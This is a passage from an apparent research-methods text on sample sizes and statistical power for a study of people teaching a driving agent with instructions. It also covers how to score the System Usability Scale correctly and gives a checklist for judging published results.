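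In the driving study, the amount of driving recorded differed between the groups by 4,245 time steps. The pooled standard deviation was about 4,993, so the difference was 4,245/4,993 = 0.85 standard deviations, and the formula gives 15.7/0.85² + 1 ≈ 23 people per group. The table repeats this calculation for other measures, assuming the true differences equal the observed ones.

| Measure | Difference, in standard deviations | People per group for 80% power |
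|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | 0.85 | 23 |
| Rating for the familiar track | 0.70 | 33 |
| Session length | 0.57 | 50 |
| Rating for new tracks | 0.30 | 180 |
| Final speed on the familiar track | 0.16 | 600 |

With 17 people per group, a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations in the ratings for new tracks would produce a significant result only about 13% of the time, so the non-significant result is weak evidence against a difference of that size. A study this small has 80% power only if the true difference is about one standard deviation, which is 2 points on the rating scale, 12 units of final speed or 13 minutes of teaching.

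The table's figure of 23 people per group may be too few for a new study. With 17 per group, a difference has to reach about 0.7 standard deviations to be significant, so significant results from small studies tend to be exaggerated. Journals also prefer to publish significant results, so Bartlett and colleagues advise cautious estimates. If the true difference in recorded driving is 0.5 standard deviations, a replication needs 64 people per group.

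The two-by-two design needs even more people if it is meant to isolate the effect of the words. The advantage of 8.1 on new tracks was about 0.87 standard deviations, judging by its reported precision. If the instructions account for half of that advantage and the structure for the rest, comparing the full method with the structure-only group would take about 84 people in each. If instructions also help both kinds of policy equally, researchers can compare everyone who gave instructions with everyone who did not, which would take about 42 people in each of the four groups, or 168 in total.

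Finding out whether instructions help one policy *more* than the other is harder. Bartlett and colleagues calculate that a two-by-two study with separate groups needs 125 people to detect a medium interaction effect, which here means that the benefit of instructions differs between the two policies by a full standard deviation. Most laboratories will not manage to run that many half-hour sessions in person. A sensible compromise is to test only the full method and the structure-only version with new participants, since that comparison tests the words most directly.

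### Scoring the usability scale

On the System Usability Scale, which John Brooke published in 1996, people answer the ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements praise the system and the even-numbered ones criticize it, so the scoring has to reverse half of the answers:

$$\text{SUS} = 2.5 \left[ \sum_{\text{odd}} (x_i - 1) + \sum_{\text{even}} (5 - x_i) \right]$$

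Each statement contributes 0 to 4 points, so the sum ranges from 0 to 40, and the multiplication converts it to a score from 0 to 100. The table shows what happens if researchers add up the answers without reversing any.

| Participant | Answers to praise | Answers to criticism | Correct score | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delighted | 5 | 1 | 100 | 30 |
| Fairly satisfied | 4 | 2 | 75 | 30 |
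| Neutral | 3 | 3 | 50 | 30 |
| Hates the system | 1 | 5 | 0 | 30 |

Readers would need the individual answers to tell whether the driving study's averages are plain sums. Researchers should publish those answers, or at least state the score's range.

The scale also affects how many people a non-inferiority margin requires. If the driving study's totals were out of 40, a study with a margin of 5 points on the 100-point scale would need about 27 people per group. If answers varied twice as much, it would need about four times as many.

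### A checklist for reading a published result

- **Comparison:** Did the groups differ only in whether the agent received instructions, or also in the type of policy, the feedback or the help from a language model?
- **Matching:** Did the researchers hold demonstrations, time or performance equal, and does their conclusion answer the corresponding question?
- **Recordings:** Did people teach the version that the researchers tested, or did the researchers reuse recordings made for another version?
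- **Teachers:** How much experience did they have with the task, the controls and machine learning, and was it similar in all groups?
- **Independent results:** How many separately taught agents does the result rest on, regardless of the number of test runs?
- **Advance decisions:** Did the researchers fix the sample size, exclusions, tests and main comparison before seeing the data?
- **Ratings:** Had people seen the agent do what they were rating, and did they know which method had produced it?
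- **"No difference":** Is there a margin with a reason behind it, and does the whole confidence interval lie inside?
- **Size:** What is the smallest difference that the study had a good chance of detecting, and would a smaller one still matter to a user?
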